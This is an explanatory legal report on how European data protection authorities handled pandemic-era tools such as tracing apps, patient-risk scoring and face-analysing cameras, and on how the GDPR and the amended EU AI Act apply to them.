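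Italy's screening programme for type 1 diabetes and coeliac disease in children shows what a fuller text involves. The Garante gave three opinions on successive drafts of the decree in 2025. They covered who would be responsible for each step, how regional systems would send data to the national platform, and who could see a child's name. The regions asked for changes after the first opinion, and the ministry had to revise the division of responsibilities and the technical rules. Eleven months passed between the first and third opinions. That is acceptable for a long-term screening programme but far too slow for an epidemic, so a government that expects to need patient scoring in the next one should write the law beforehand.

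Consent was the remaining option, but it suits this purpose badly. A health authority would first have to contact everyone to ask for consent, and the results would leave out the people hardest to reach. Patients would also need an explanation of how the scoring worked. Creatori di futuro's *L'algoritmo deve essere trasparente, la Cassazione rilancia il GDPR* describes a Court of Cassation ruling that consent to an automated decision is invalid if the person was not adequately informed about the algorithm's logic.

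### Profiling and automated decisions

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, work performance or movements. Ranking patients by their risk of complications clearly qualifies, even if the software only adds up points. The GDPR permits profiling but requires a legal basis for it, as for any other processing, and gives people the right to object in many cases.

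Article 22 is stricter but covers less. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If they use sensitive data, the controller also needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, because the exceptions for medical care and public health are not enough.

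If Article 22 had applied to the Friuli rankings, the health authorities' main defence would therefore have failed at once. The Garante did not rely on Article 22. The articles listed for the Friuli Occidentale fine concern lawfulness, sensitive data, information and impact assessments.

Whether the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions applied depends on how staff used the algorithm's results. If a doctor reviewed each patient's file before deciding whom to call, a person made the decision. If staff simply followed a waiting list ordered by score, the decision was automated in practice, and a delay in treatment could easily be significant enough for the rule to apply.

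The Court of Justice has since made it harder to argue that a decision is not automated because a human takes the last step. In December 2023, it held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A hospital that draws strongly on a risk score is in a similar position. The ruling came a year after the Friuli fines, so the Garante could not have relied on it.

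Human review also tends to be better at catching patients an algorithm wrongly selects than patients it wrongly leaves out. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 of a doctor's 1,500 patients. The doctor can read those 100 files and remove anyone who does not belong, but nobody reads the other 1,400. A patient wrongly left out gets no human judgment unless the doctor happens to remember them. Checking a random sample of patients with low scores would reveal some of these mistakes.

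Such mistakes are unlikely to affect all patients equally. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so an algorithm that counts diagnoses will tend to rate them as healthier than they are. The Milan doctors also mostly called the patients they knew best, so both the doctors and a score with this weakness could have missed the same people.

In December 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, set out three principles for decisions by algorithm. People must be able to learn that an automated process concerns them and how it works, an algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, and it must not discriminate. In *Regolare il futuro*, a speech given as the Garante's president, Stanzione (2024) summed up the authority's October 2023 guidance on AI in health care in much the same terms.

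The Garante's 2025 report cites Articles 4 and 22 to support its view that profiling patients of the national health service requires an express law. That goes further than the text of Article 22, which requires authorisation only for decisions made without meaningful human involvement and allows explicit consent as an alternative. Article 9 and the Italian code together support the Garante's position better.

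### Three things a camera can do with a face

Software that analyses faces may check for a mask, confirm that someone is who they claim to be, or try to identify a stranger. A photograph becomes biometric data, and therefore sensitive, only when software extracts measurements from the face, usually called a template, that can identify the person or confirm their identity.

| Task | What the software compares | Is it sensitive data? |
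|---|---|---|
| Detecting a mask | Nothing. It classifies a face as covered or uncovered. | Normally no, but it is still personal data if the picture shows a recognisable person. |
| Verifying a known person | One new face with one stored face | Yes |
| Identifying a stranger | One new face with many stored faces | Yes, including for people who are not in the database |

False matches also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. In a verification, an impostor has a 0.01% chance of passing. If a station compares each traveller with a list of 1,000 wanted people, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 9.5%, assuming the errors are independent. With 50,000 travellers a day, the station would falsely match roughly 4,800 of them.

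### Mask detection in the Paris metro

In May 2020 the Paris transport operator RATP began a trial at Châtelet–Les Halles, one of the city's busiest stations. Software from Datakalab analysed camera images to estimate the share of travellers wearing masks, which had just become compulsory on public transport. The system was designed to produce statistics and did not name people or help anyone fine them.

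The French authority, the CNIL, objected that travellers could not effectively opt out. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to processing that relies on a public task or legitimate interests. The software analysed travellers' faces before they could refuse, and someone who needed the station could hardly avoid the cameras. RATP ended the trial in June.

RATP's best argument was that the system kept only percentages, which considerably limits the harm because nobody can be identified from a percentage. But to produce those percentages, the software had to process recognisable faces, if only for a moment. The Court of Justice's later ruling on the Czech certificate app confirms that the GDPR covers processing even when nothing is stored. The right to object therefore applies while the software is processing the faces.

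The government solved the problem with a decree of 10 March 2021, which allowed transport operators to use mask detection for one year to measure compliance and adapt their information campaigns. The decree also removed the right to object, as Article 23 of the GDPR permits when a legal measure respects the essence of people's rights and is necessary and proportionate. The CNIL had examined a draft in December 2020 and stressed that the system was not face recognition.

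The decree provided a public rule, a limited purpose and an end date, which temperature checks at the Belgian airports had lacked. It is weakest on necessity, because staff with clickers could have counted masks at a sample of stations, and a sample is usually accurate enough for planning a poster campaign. If staff observe 1,000 randomly chosen travellers and 90% wear masks, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Cameras could count continuously and at more stations, but a government would have to explain why it needed such detail.

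### Selfies in quarantine

People using Poland's quarantine app, *Kwarantanna domowa*, registered with a photograph of themselves. The app then asked for selfies at unpredictable times and gave them 20 minutes to take each one. Software verified their identity by comparing the selfie with the registered photograph, while the phone's location showed whether they were at home. Failing to respond could lead to a visit from the police.

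Face recognition served a purpose here because location data shows only where the phone is, and a person could go out and leave it at home. The selfie connects the phone to its owner. Police could have checked in person, but regular visits to every household would have taken many officers and exposed them to infection. A video call would have been less intrusive, since an officer could recognise the person without software creating a biometric template, but every check would have required staff.

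Poland made the app compulsory in April 2020, with exceptions, so consent could not justify the use of biometric data. The government needed a law with specific safeguards, not just an obligation to install the app. A suitable law would also have covered how long the photographs were kept, who could see them and what happened when the software failed to recognise someone.

That last point matters because users had to pass the check repeatedly. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of genuine selfies and asked for three a day, a person who complied for 14 days would have a 34% chance of at least one false rejection. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an officer should compare the two pictures before anyone sends a patrol. Without that step, an automated mismatch alone would send police to someone's home. Poland's data protection authority could have examined these questions, but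 it declined the ombudsman's request to evaluate the app.

### Face recognition after the pandemic

In a 2025 case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, looked closely at where the templates were stored. Milan's Linate airport let passengers register their faces and then pass through security and boarding gates without showing documents. The system, FaceBoarding, had involved 24,550 people by 31 July 2025. The Garante ordered the airport to suspend it on 11 September.

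The scheme was voluntary, unlike Poland's, but the airport operator kept registered passengers' templates in a central archive instead of leaving them under each passenger's exclusive control. The EDPB had concluded in 2024 that such an arrangement was incompatible with the GDPR's rules on security and data protection by design. The Garante also found that the operator had not encrypted the stored templates and could keep them for up to 12 months. Some gates also served unregistered passengers, and the cameras processed their biometric data without explicit consent.

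The problem with the shared gates would affect any system that searches a crowd for particular people, such as a thermal camera with face recognition. The software has to create a template of every face before it can check them against the list. An operator might get valid consent from the people it wants to recognise, but not from everyone else who walks past, so the operator would need a law that covers both groups.

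A university case shows that human review does not make up for a missing legal basis. In September 2021 the Garante fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 for its use of Respondus software to supervise remote exams during the pandemic. The software recorded students on video and flagged unusual behaviour for the teacher to review. The Garante found that the software processed biometric data without a valid legal basis, and that students could not consent freely because the university held power over them. It also criticised the information given to students, the impact assessment and the transfer of data to the United States. Teachers decided whether anyone had cheated, but only after the software had analysed every student who sat the exam.

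## Choosing a corrective measure and defending it in court

An authority that finds a fault in a tool must then choose a corrective measure. Three authorities chose different measures, each with a drawback: Norway's banned Smittestopp, France's issued a formal notice over StopCovid, and Belgium's imposed fines over the airport cameras.

### From a warning to a fine

Article 58(2) of the GDPR lists ten corrective powers. An authority can warn a controller about processing that has not started. It can reprimand a controller for an infringement, which puts the breach on record but requires nothing further. It can order the controller to comply with a person's request to exercise their data rights, erase data, stop sending data abroad or bring the processing into compliance by a set date. It can ban the processing temporarily or permanently. It can also impose a fine, either in addition to these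 measures or instead of them.

The GDPR does not rank the corrective powers, so the ranking has to come from practice. Ruelle (2024), in *Les sanctions*, reviewed five years of decisions by Belgium's data protection authority, the APD. The APD tends to reprimand controllers for a first, minor and accidental breach, such as an email that showed every recipient's address to the others. A controller that corrects the fault during the proceedings may also receive only a reprimand. The authority orders compliance when a controller has skipped a required step, such as an impact assessment. It reserves heavier measures for bodies that routinely ignore people's requests.

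An authority can also order a controller to erase data even if nobody has requested it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in March 2024 in case C-46/23, about a Budapest district that had gathered residents' data to hand out pandemic aid. The power matters most for tools that patients did not know about, such as the Friuli patient rankings.

### What speaks for each measure in an emergency

A ban takes effect at once and needs less proof than a fine, because the authority does not have to show intent or negligence. But people lose whatever benefit the tool had, and if the authority is wrong, the epidemic continues while the appeal is heard. A ban therefore suits a fault in the basic design, such as Smittestopp's use of GPS and a central server, which Norway's institute could not have removed in a week.

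A formal notice lets the controller keep the tool running while repairing it. This suited StopCovid, whose main fault was a missing filter, which an update could add. But users of the old version stayed exposed in the meantime, and a formal notice depends on the controller's willingness to comply.

A fine comes late, because the authority has to investigate, hear the controller and justify the amount. Fines are useful, though, because controllers contest them and the resulting judgments guide everyone else. Karantinas had been offline for three and a half years when the Court of Justice ruled on it. If the Lithuanian inspectorate had only suspended the app, the centre would have had little reason to sue, and the Court would probably never have ruled.

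The cheapest measure is a warning before launch, but an authority can only warn about plans it has heard of.

### How an authority arrives at an amount

Article 83(2) lists eleven factors that the authority must weigh both when deciding whether to fine and when setting the amount. Some concern the harm, including how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and whether the data were sensitive. Most concern the controller's conduct, such as its intent or negligence, safeguards, past infringements, efforts to limit the damage and cooperation with the authority. The last covers any other aggravating or mitigating circumstance. An emergency falls under this last factor because the GDPR does not list it separately.

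In the Brussels Airport case, some factors supported a higher fine and others a lower one. The data concerned health, and the airport's own assessment had recorded that no law allowed the checks. But the checks took place during the pandemic, a federal protocol seemed to require them, and the cameras kept only 15 pictures. Because the GDPR does not assign weights to the factors, two careful authorities could set quite different fines in the same case.

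The GDPR's maximum fines are far above any that authorities imposed in these cases. A controller that neglects duties such as impact assessments or security can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaching the basic principles, lacking a legal basis or disobeying an authority's order. The largest fine in these cases was €200,000, which is 1% of €20 million.

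Article 83(7) lets each country decide whether and how far its authority may fine public bodies. Germany, Austria and Spain generally exempt them. France exempts the state but not its towns. Belgium exempts public authorities, except public-law bodies that sell goods or services on a market. Lithuania caps such fines at 1% of the body's annual budget, up to €60,000, so the health centre's €12,000 fine was a fifth of the maximum. Italy and Norway have no general exemption.

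All the other corrective measures remain available against a body exempt from fines. Spain's authority could reprimand SEDIA over Radar COVID but could not have fined it, however serious the breach. When a public body and a company share the blame, an exemption can oddly leave only the company facing a fine. Under Spanish or German rules, the company behind Karantinas could still have owed €3,000, but the centre, which the inspectorate fined €12,000, would have owed nothing.

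### The main cases side by side

The table counts days from the tool's launch or, for Radar COVID, from the start of its pilot. The "first step" is the authority's earliest dated action, which may be only a letter with questions.

| Tool and country | Main defect | Measure | First step | Final decision | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karantinas, Lithuania | Unlawful large-scale processing, no adequate impact assessment | Suspension, then fines of €12,000 and €3,000 | Day 44, investigation | Day 326 | EU court gave guidance; national outcome unknown |
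| Smittestopp, Norway | Disproportionate tracking | Temporary ban | Day 57, notice of the ban | Day 76 to 90 | No appeal recorded |
| StopCovid, France | Uploaded contacts it should have filtered out | Formal notice | Day 48, notice | Day 93, case closed | No penalty to appeal |
| Radar COVID, Spain | Late assessment, misleading privacy policy | Reprimand | 39 days before the pilot, inquiry announced | Day 599 | Authority stood by its decision on internal appeal |
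| Brussels Airport cameras, Belgium | No legal basis | Fines of €200,000 and €20,000, reprimands | Day 2, questions | Day 658 | Airport: partly annulled; rescue company: annulled |
| Charleroi airport cameras, Belgium | No legal basis | Fine of €100,000, reprimand | Day 74, inspection | Day 658 | Cut to €25,000 |
| Friuli patient rankings, Italy | No legal basis | Three fines of €55,000, erasure | Not known | December 2022; start date not known | One annulled, then the highest court sided with the authority |
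| European Parliament test-booking site | Trackers, transfers to the US | Reprimand, one month to correct the notice | Not known | Day 462 | No appeal recorded |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Liberties' *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps in the EU* says Karantinas started on 7 April 2020, three days later than the date given by the Court of Justice. The Charleroi inspection date comes from the Dutch version of that decision, the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 47/2022* (2022). For Norway, the sources give only the month of the final ban. IAPP's *Norwegian DPA adopts temporary data processing ban for contact tracing app*, a news item from a privacy professionals' association, mentions both the ban and a consultation still open until 15 July, which places the ban in the first half of the month.

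### Bans took weeks and fines took years

Karantinas stopped on day 52 and Smittestopp stopped collecting data on day 61, an average of about 57 days. The fines came on day 326 in Lithuania and day 658 in Belgium. The three fined tools with known start dates averaged 547 days, nearly ten times as long. This ratio is only a rough indication because there are so few cases, and one authority decided two of them on the same day. The Lithuanian case is a cleaner comparison because the authority, the app and the facts were the same, and there the fine took about six times as long as the stop.

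Neither stop needed a final decision: a request was enough in Lithuania and a notice in Norway.

The delay in the Belgian case came after the authority learned of the cameras. According to the Dutch text of its decision, the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit read about them in the press and sent its first questions two days after they were switched on. The inspectors delivered their report 216 days later. Another 232 days passed before the hearing, and 208 more before the decision. During those last 208 days, the authority told both companies what it intended to fine them and gave them a chance to respond. Those steps protect the accused, and an authority that skipped them would probably lose in court.

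The Belgian data protection authority could have acted faster, because Belgian law lets its inspectors suspend processing for up to three months when necessary to prevent serious harm that would be hard to repair. Instead, the checks continued until the airport ended them, in October 2020 for arriving passengers and in January 2021 for departing ones.

### How much of the fines survived

The authorities in the table imposed fines totalling €500,000: €320,000 in Belgium, €165,000 in Italy and €15,000 in Lithuania. The Belgian appeal court cut the fines for Charleroi and the rescue company by a combined €95,000, and how much it left of Brussels Airport's €200,000 fine is not public. The only sum known to have survived an appeal is Charleroi's €25,000. If every open question were resolved in the authorities' favour, as much as €405,000 might still stand. The share of the total still standing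 could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 81%, which is far too wide a range to give a survival rate.

The legal findings held up better than the fines. Of the eight bodies fined, only the rescue company is known to have had the entire decision against it permanently annulled.

Belgian fines often shrink on appeal. Belga News Agency's *Belgian GDPR fines translate to 1.2 million euros over five years* reports that the authority had imposed €2.2 million, but the Market Court overturned more than €800,000 and deducted a further €234,000, reducing the total by about 47%.

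The court often objects to the reasoning behind the amount of a fine. In June 2023 it agreed with the authority that the postal company bpost had broken the rules, but cut a €10,000 fine to one euro because the authority had not properly justified the figure. The law firm Keller and Heckman thought this might eventually lead to higher fines by pushing the authority towards a public method of calculating them. The authority later disputed the court's power to set amounts itself, in a case about another one-euro fine, on the Belgian railways. Inside Privacy's *Belgian High Court Confirms Full Judicial Review of Supervisory Authority Decisions* reports that the authority lost in January 2026.

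The airport decisions had a similar weakness. The authority said it had taken the health crisis into account. Aviation24.be's *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines the airports of Brussels and Charleroi* reports that the authority also said it had informed organisations about the rules on temperature checks from the start of the pandemic. The Market Court still held that the authority had given mitigating circumstances too little weight. An authority would be safer stating the starting amount of the fine, the deduction for the emergency and the result.

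A regulator that chooses a milder measure can still lose in court. In December 2025 the Market Court annulled reprimands against two companies over a marketing campaign for health screenings, because it accepted that they had a legitimate interest. PPC Land's *Belgian court overturns data fine in direct marketing ruling* refers to a fine in its headline, but the reprimands carried none.

### Small amounts, high rankings

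Together, the two Lithuanian fines come to €3.95 for each of the 3,802 users in the Court's judgment, or €22.16 for each of the 677 people the inspectorate counted. Charleroi's original fine was 22 cents for each of the 457,000 passengers checked by the end of October 2020, and the reduced fine was about 5 cents. The GDPR does not set fines per head, and a brief check of many people may deserve a lower fine per person than a scheme that records home addresses, but no controller would find these sums frightening.

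The pandemic fines in the table are also tiny compared with GDPR fines in general. The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), from CMS, an international law firm that maintains a public database of fines, counts 2,685 fines with complete details up to 1 March 2026. These total about €6.11 billion, an average of €2.28 million each. The pandemic fines make up about 1/12,000 of that total, and the largest is less than a tenth of the average.

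The average is misleading, however, because a single fine of €1.2 billion against Meta accounts for a fifth of the total. Without it, the average would drop to about €1.83 million. Rankings give a better idea of a typical fine. In CMS's GDPR Enforcement Tracker, Brussels Airport's fine ranks 350th out of 3,050 and Charleroi's ranks 477th out of 3,059, so both were larger than more than four-fifths of the fines on record. A €300 fine on an employee of a German COVID test centre, who used a visitor's details to send private WhatsApp messages, ranks 2,946th.

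Those rankings use the original amounts of the fines. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker still shows €100,000 for Charleroi, four times the amount the court upheld. Appeals can distort the totals much more. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set aside a €746 million fine against Amazon, about 12% of the total fines CMS had counted.

### What fine trackers leave out

CMS warns that the real number of cases is probably much higher than its database suggests, because countries publish their decisions to different degrees, and in some, publication is a separate penalty. A list of fines also omits reprimands, bans and notices, so it would leave out half the cases in the table. It would also leave out most proceedings against public bodies in countries that exempt them from fines, although public bodies ran most of the pandemic's tools.

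Much of an authority's work ends without a corrective measure. The Paris transport operator dropped its mask-detection trial after the CNIL objected, and Italy's health ministry received a list of 12 corrections two weeks before the national launch of Immuni. In 2022 Belgium's Autorité de protection des données published 278 opinions on draft rules and closed 139 mediation cases, 64 of them successfully.

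Even those figures should be interpreted with care. The Belgian authority had eight lawyers for such work, compared with 32 at the CNIL, yet it issued about twice as many opinions in 2021. From May 2022 it answered some requests with standard drafting advice, without examining the text, and this accounted for 73 of its 278 opinions that year. The authority warned that a body applying a badly drafted law might later face a complaint before its litigation chamber.

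Some data protection authorities had no part in developing their country's app. Bulgaria's app, ViruSafe, asked for users' age and chronic illnesses, could collect their GPS location and stored the data centrally. Its terms let the health ministry pass data to unspecified "competent authorities". Liberties reports that the national data protection authority took no part in developing the app or assessing its compliance, and that the ministry refused to give its impact assessment to the Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group. Hungary's authority had no role in developing its country's centralised app either. The Czech authority complained that the health ministry had not given it the documents it needed to assess the risks.

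Bulgaria's ViruSafe used location data and a central database, two of the features that led to the ban on Norway's Smittestopp, though ViruSafe users could choose whether to share their location. ViruSafe does not appear in the enforcement record. The different outcomes may reflect differences between the two authorities more than differences between the apps.

Publicity also influenced which tools came under scrutiny. Press reports prompted the first questions to Brussels Airport and, according to Liberties, led to the suspension of Karantinas. A hospital algorithm unknown to journalists would have been much less likely to attract an inspector. The eight cases were selected partly by publicity and arose under national laws that differ on fines, health data and what a statute must contain, so they cannot support statistics about Europe as a whole.

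### Too lenient, or in the way?

Those who think the authorities were too lenient have a good deal of evidence. Poland's authority declined to evaluate a compulsory app that used face recognition. Spain's took 599 days from the start of the Radar COVID pilot to reprimand SEDIA. The Lithuanian inspectorate found intentional, unlawful processing on a large scale and imposed fines of about €4 per user. The authorities' advice was also easy to ignore. Belgium's authority repeatedly criticised the country's central tracing database. The Human Rights League, a campaign group, still had to challenge the database in the Constitutional Court and ask a civil court to stop the public health institute collecting the data.

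The charge is less convincing if it is based on the size of the fines. The tools that tracked people's location most closely in Lithuania and Norway were offline within about two months, which no fine could have achieved. The Belgian judges thought the airport fines were too high. The lack of action in Poland and the 658 days in Belgium are harder to excuse.

The opposite complaint comes mainly from the bodies that had to stop processing data or pay a fine. In its reply to the authority, published by DataGuidance, Norway's public health institute said the app was crucial at every stage of the epidemic. Brussels Airport objected to being fined for following government rules. The possible harm to patients from the Friuli decisions is a more serious concern.

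In Liberties' figures, the countries with the most involved authorities did not have the fewest tracing-app users, which suggests that supervision did not generally obstruct the apps. By February 2021, downloads had reached 45% of the population in Finland, where the authority gave the app a positive assessment, and 38% in Denmark, where the developers had involved the authority. In Bulgaria and Hungary, whose authorities had no role in development, downloads stood at about 0.8% in September 2020. Uptake was also low in Croatia, where only 2% of the population downloaded the app although the authority took part in the impact assessment. Advertising and trust in government probably explain more of the variation than the authorities' actions do.

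Norway remains the best case for the obstruction view, since it had no tracing app for 188 days while infections rose. But the authority was one of several critics. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* notes that parliament and the ministry's own experts wanted changes and that Amnesty International classed the app as a highly invasive surveillance tool. The ministry then waited until October to order a replacement, which took at most 81 days to deliver. If it had ordered one on the day the first app stopped collecting data, work at the same pace would have delivered it by about 5 September, before most of the year's infections.

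## Applying the AI Act to the same kinds of tool

A health authority that launched the same tools today would still have to comply with the GDPR and check whether the EU's *AI Act* (2024) also applies. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems. Makers of high-risk systems must show that they meet these requirements before anyone uses them, much as makers of lifts and toys must under EU law. Makers and users of most other AI systems have few duties or none.

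The EU amended the AI Act in summer 2026 through the AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, so none of them applies as of December 2026.

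### Four pandemic tools, classified

An assessor first asks whether the tool is an AI system and, if so, whether the Act bans its use. A tool that is not banned can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or recognising faces at a distance. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must check that product before sale. For health tools, the relevant products are medical devices.

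| Tool | AI system? | Banned? | High-risk under Annex III? | High-risk as a medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing app with fixed rules | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Patient-risk algorithm | Yes if trained on patients' records; doubtful if it only adds up points | No, if used only for care | Doubtful; depends on what the score decides | Probably, if a company sells it; doubtful if a hospital builds its own |
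| Mask-detecting camera | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Quarantine app that checks faces | Yes | No | Probably not | No |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, which describes most contact-tracing apps. The boundary is not sharp, though, because the AI Omnibus adds a list of technologies for the bodies that inspect AI systems, and that list includes "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", which also run on rules that people wrote.

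A tracing app would contain an AI system if its developers trained a model to estimate distance from Bluetooth signals, but Annex III does not list such apps. A manufacturer might present the app as a medical device because it helps prevent disease, but software that does not inform diagnosis or treatment normally falls into the lowest device class, which requires no outside check. Even Norway's first Smittestopp, which tracked users' location continuously, would therefore not have been subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

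The mask-detecting camera uses a trained model, so it is an AI system. It does not identify anyone, so the ban on real-time face recognition by police does not apply. It also falls outside the Annex III category of systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, because wearing a mask is not such a characteristic.

Article 50(3) of the AI Act imposes a lesser duty on anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system, which is to tell the people exposed to it. The duty probably does not apply to mask detection, because a mask is not a feature of the body. There is some doubt because the AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the GDPR's condition that the data can identify someone or confirm their identity, so software could sort people by biometric data under the AI Act without processing any under the GDPR. An operator could meet the duty, if it applies,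 with a sign at the station entrance.

Adding face recognition to the same camera would make it high-risk. The Act would ban police from using it live in public places except for a few purposes, including finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Another exception covers a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life, which a government might try to apply to an epidemic. But police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for, so the exception could not justify scanning a crowd for people without masks.

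The result for Poland's quarantine app is the strangest of the four. The app was compulsory and could bring police to the door, yet it would probably have fewer duties than CV-sorting software, which the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives as an example of high-risk AI. Annex III covers remote biometric identification but expressly excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. Remote identification also works without the person's active involvement, whereas someone in quarantine has to take a selfie. Annex III also lists tools that help law-enforcement authorities evaluate the reliability of evidence, but a failed selfie check produces evidence rather than evaluating it.

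### Two routes for the patient-risk algorithm

The GDPR applied to the Friuli ranking in the same way whether it was a trained model or a table of points. Under the AI Act, the health authorities might have duties only if it was a trained model. This gives hospitals a reason to prefer a simple table, which may be good because doctors can check its arithmetic.

If the tool is a trained model, the Act bans using it for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that leads to unfavourable treatment that is either disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A health score that guides care does not fit that description, but it could if an employer obtained it and used it to choose whom to dismiss.

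Two entries in point 5 of Annex III come close to covering the Friuli tool. One covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. The other covers the triage of emergency patients. If a high score only prompts a warning call from a doctor, everyone remains eligible for the same care, and neither entry fits well. If the score sets a patient's place on a waiting list, a provider could argue that a delay doesn't change eligibility. That argument gets weaker as the delay gets longer, and a cautious authority would treat the waiting-list version as high-risk.

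The provider of a system listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk status by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and ranking patients by predicted health clearly meets it, so having a doctor review the ranking would not exempt the system.

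The medical-device route depends on who made the software. EU medical-device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for predicting disease, and an outside body generally has to check software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Software that needs this check is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. But a hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid the check under certain conditions, and the tool then probably does not meet Article 6(1). The same code could therefore be high-risk at a hospital that bought it but not at one that built it.

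### What the provider and the deployer must do

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. If the Friuli region had commissioned a tool and supplied it to the three health authorities under its own name, the region would have been the provider and the authorities the deployers. That would have been fairer to the authorities than the GDPR, under which the Garante fined them for following a plan the region had specified.

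An asterisk in the table marks duties that apply only if Annex III lists the use. They do not apply to a tool that is high-risk solely as a medical device.

| Who | Duty under the AI Act | Nearest duty under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Data protection by design (Article 25) |
| Provider | Use relevant, representative data and examine them for bias (Article 10) | Accuracy (Article 5) |
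| Provider | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Accountability and records (Articles 5 and 30) |
| Provider | Tell deployers how accurate the system is and where it may fail (Article 13) | A processor's duty to assist the controller (Article 28), which is narrower |
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it (Article 14) | Human intervention in automated decisions (Article 22) |
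| Provider | Show that the system meets the requirements before its first use (Article 43) | None |
| Provider | Register the system in an EU database* (Article 49) | None |
| Deployer | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it (Article 26) | Human intervention (Article 22) |
| Deployer | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls them (Article 26) | Accuracy (Article 5) |
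| Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous and report serious incidents (Article 26) | Reporting of data breaches (Article 33) |
| Deployer | Keep the logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Storage limitation (Article 5), which pulls the other way |
| Deployer | Tell patients that the system helps make decisions about them* (Article 26) | Information duties (Articles 13 and 14) |
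| Public deployer | Register its use of the system* (Articles 26 and 49) | Internal records (Article 30) |
| Public deployer | Assess the effects on fundamental rights* (Article 27) | Impact assessment (Article 35) |

A Friuli-style score risks underrating the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. The data rules in Article 10 address this risk directly by requiring the provider to look for gaps in the data and correct the bias they cause. The GDPR's accuracy principle is weaker here, because a patient's file can be misleading even when every entry in it is correct.

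Staff who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily. These duties strengthen a doctor's review of the patients the algorithm selects, but they do not require anyone to check the patients it leaves out.

The fundamental-rights assessment overlaps with the GDPR's impact assessment, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union have now allowed deployers to copy parts of one into the other. This saves work, but anything missing from the first document, such as the medical room that Brussels Airport left out of its assessment, will also be missing from the second.

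The results of a fundamental-rights assessment normally go to the supervising authority, whereas a controller consults the data-protection authority only if a high risk remains. An authority would therefore have a better chance of noticing a missing assessment before launch than Spain's had with Radar COVID. Article 27 requires an assessment of who may suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. However, unlike Article 35 of the GDPR, it does not require an assessment of whether the tool is necessary.

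A deployer can also become a provider. If a hospital buys software for forecasting bed numbers and uses it to decide which patients are eligible for treatment, the hospital has changed the software's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies if it uses a general-purpose AI assistant for that purpose. The original provider must then share documentation and known weaknesses, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Hospital buyers should check for such a statement before signing, because if they repurpose the product anyway, they take on all of the provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

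### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus moves that date to 2 December 2027. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The text does not specify which date applies to a patient-risk tool that qualifies both under Annex III and as a regulated product, so its provider should plan to comply by the earlier one.

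A tool that a private clinic starts using before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk duties only if someone later changes its design significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to every copy of the same model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged product for years. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

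These periods are long compared with the life of an emergency tool. Italy's Immuni app ran for about 31 months, from June 2020 to the end of 2022. A public authority that launched a patient-risk model for a new epidemic in January 2027 would have 43 months before the final deadline. It could use the tool throughout the epidemic and switch it off without ever having to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

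The legislators justified the delay by pointing to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It is hard to test a product against an unfinished standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy the EU time, because the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems remain. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that businesses find the wider simplification drive too slow and costly, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

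The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may still be reduced. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists medical devices among the sectors where the two sets of rules might overlap.

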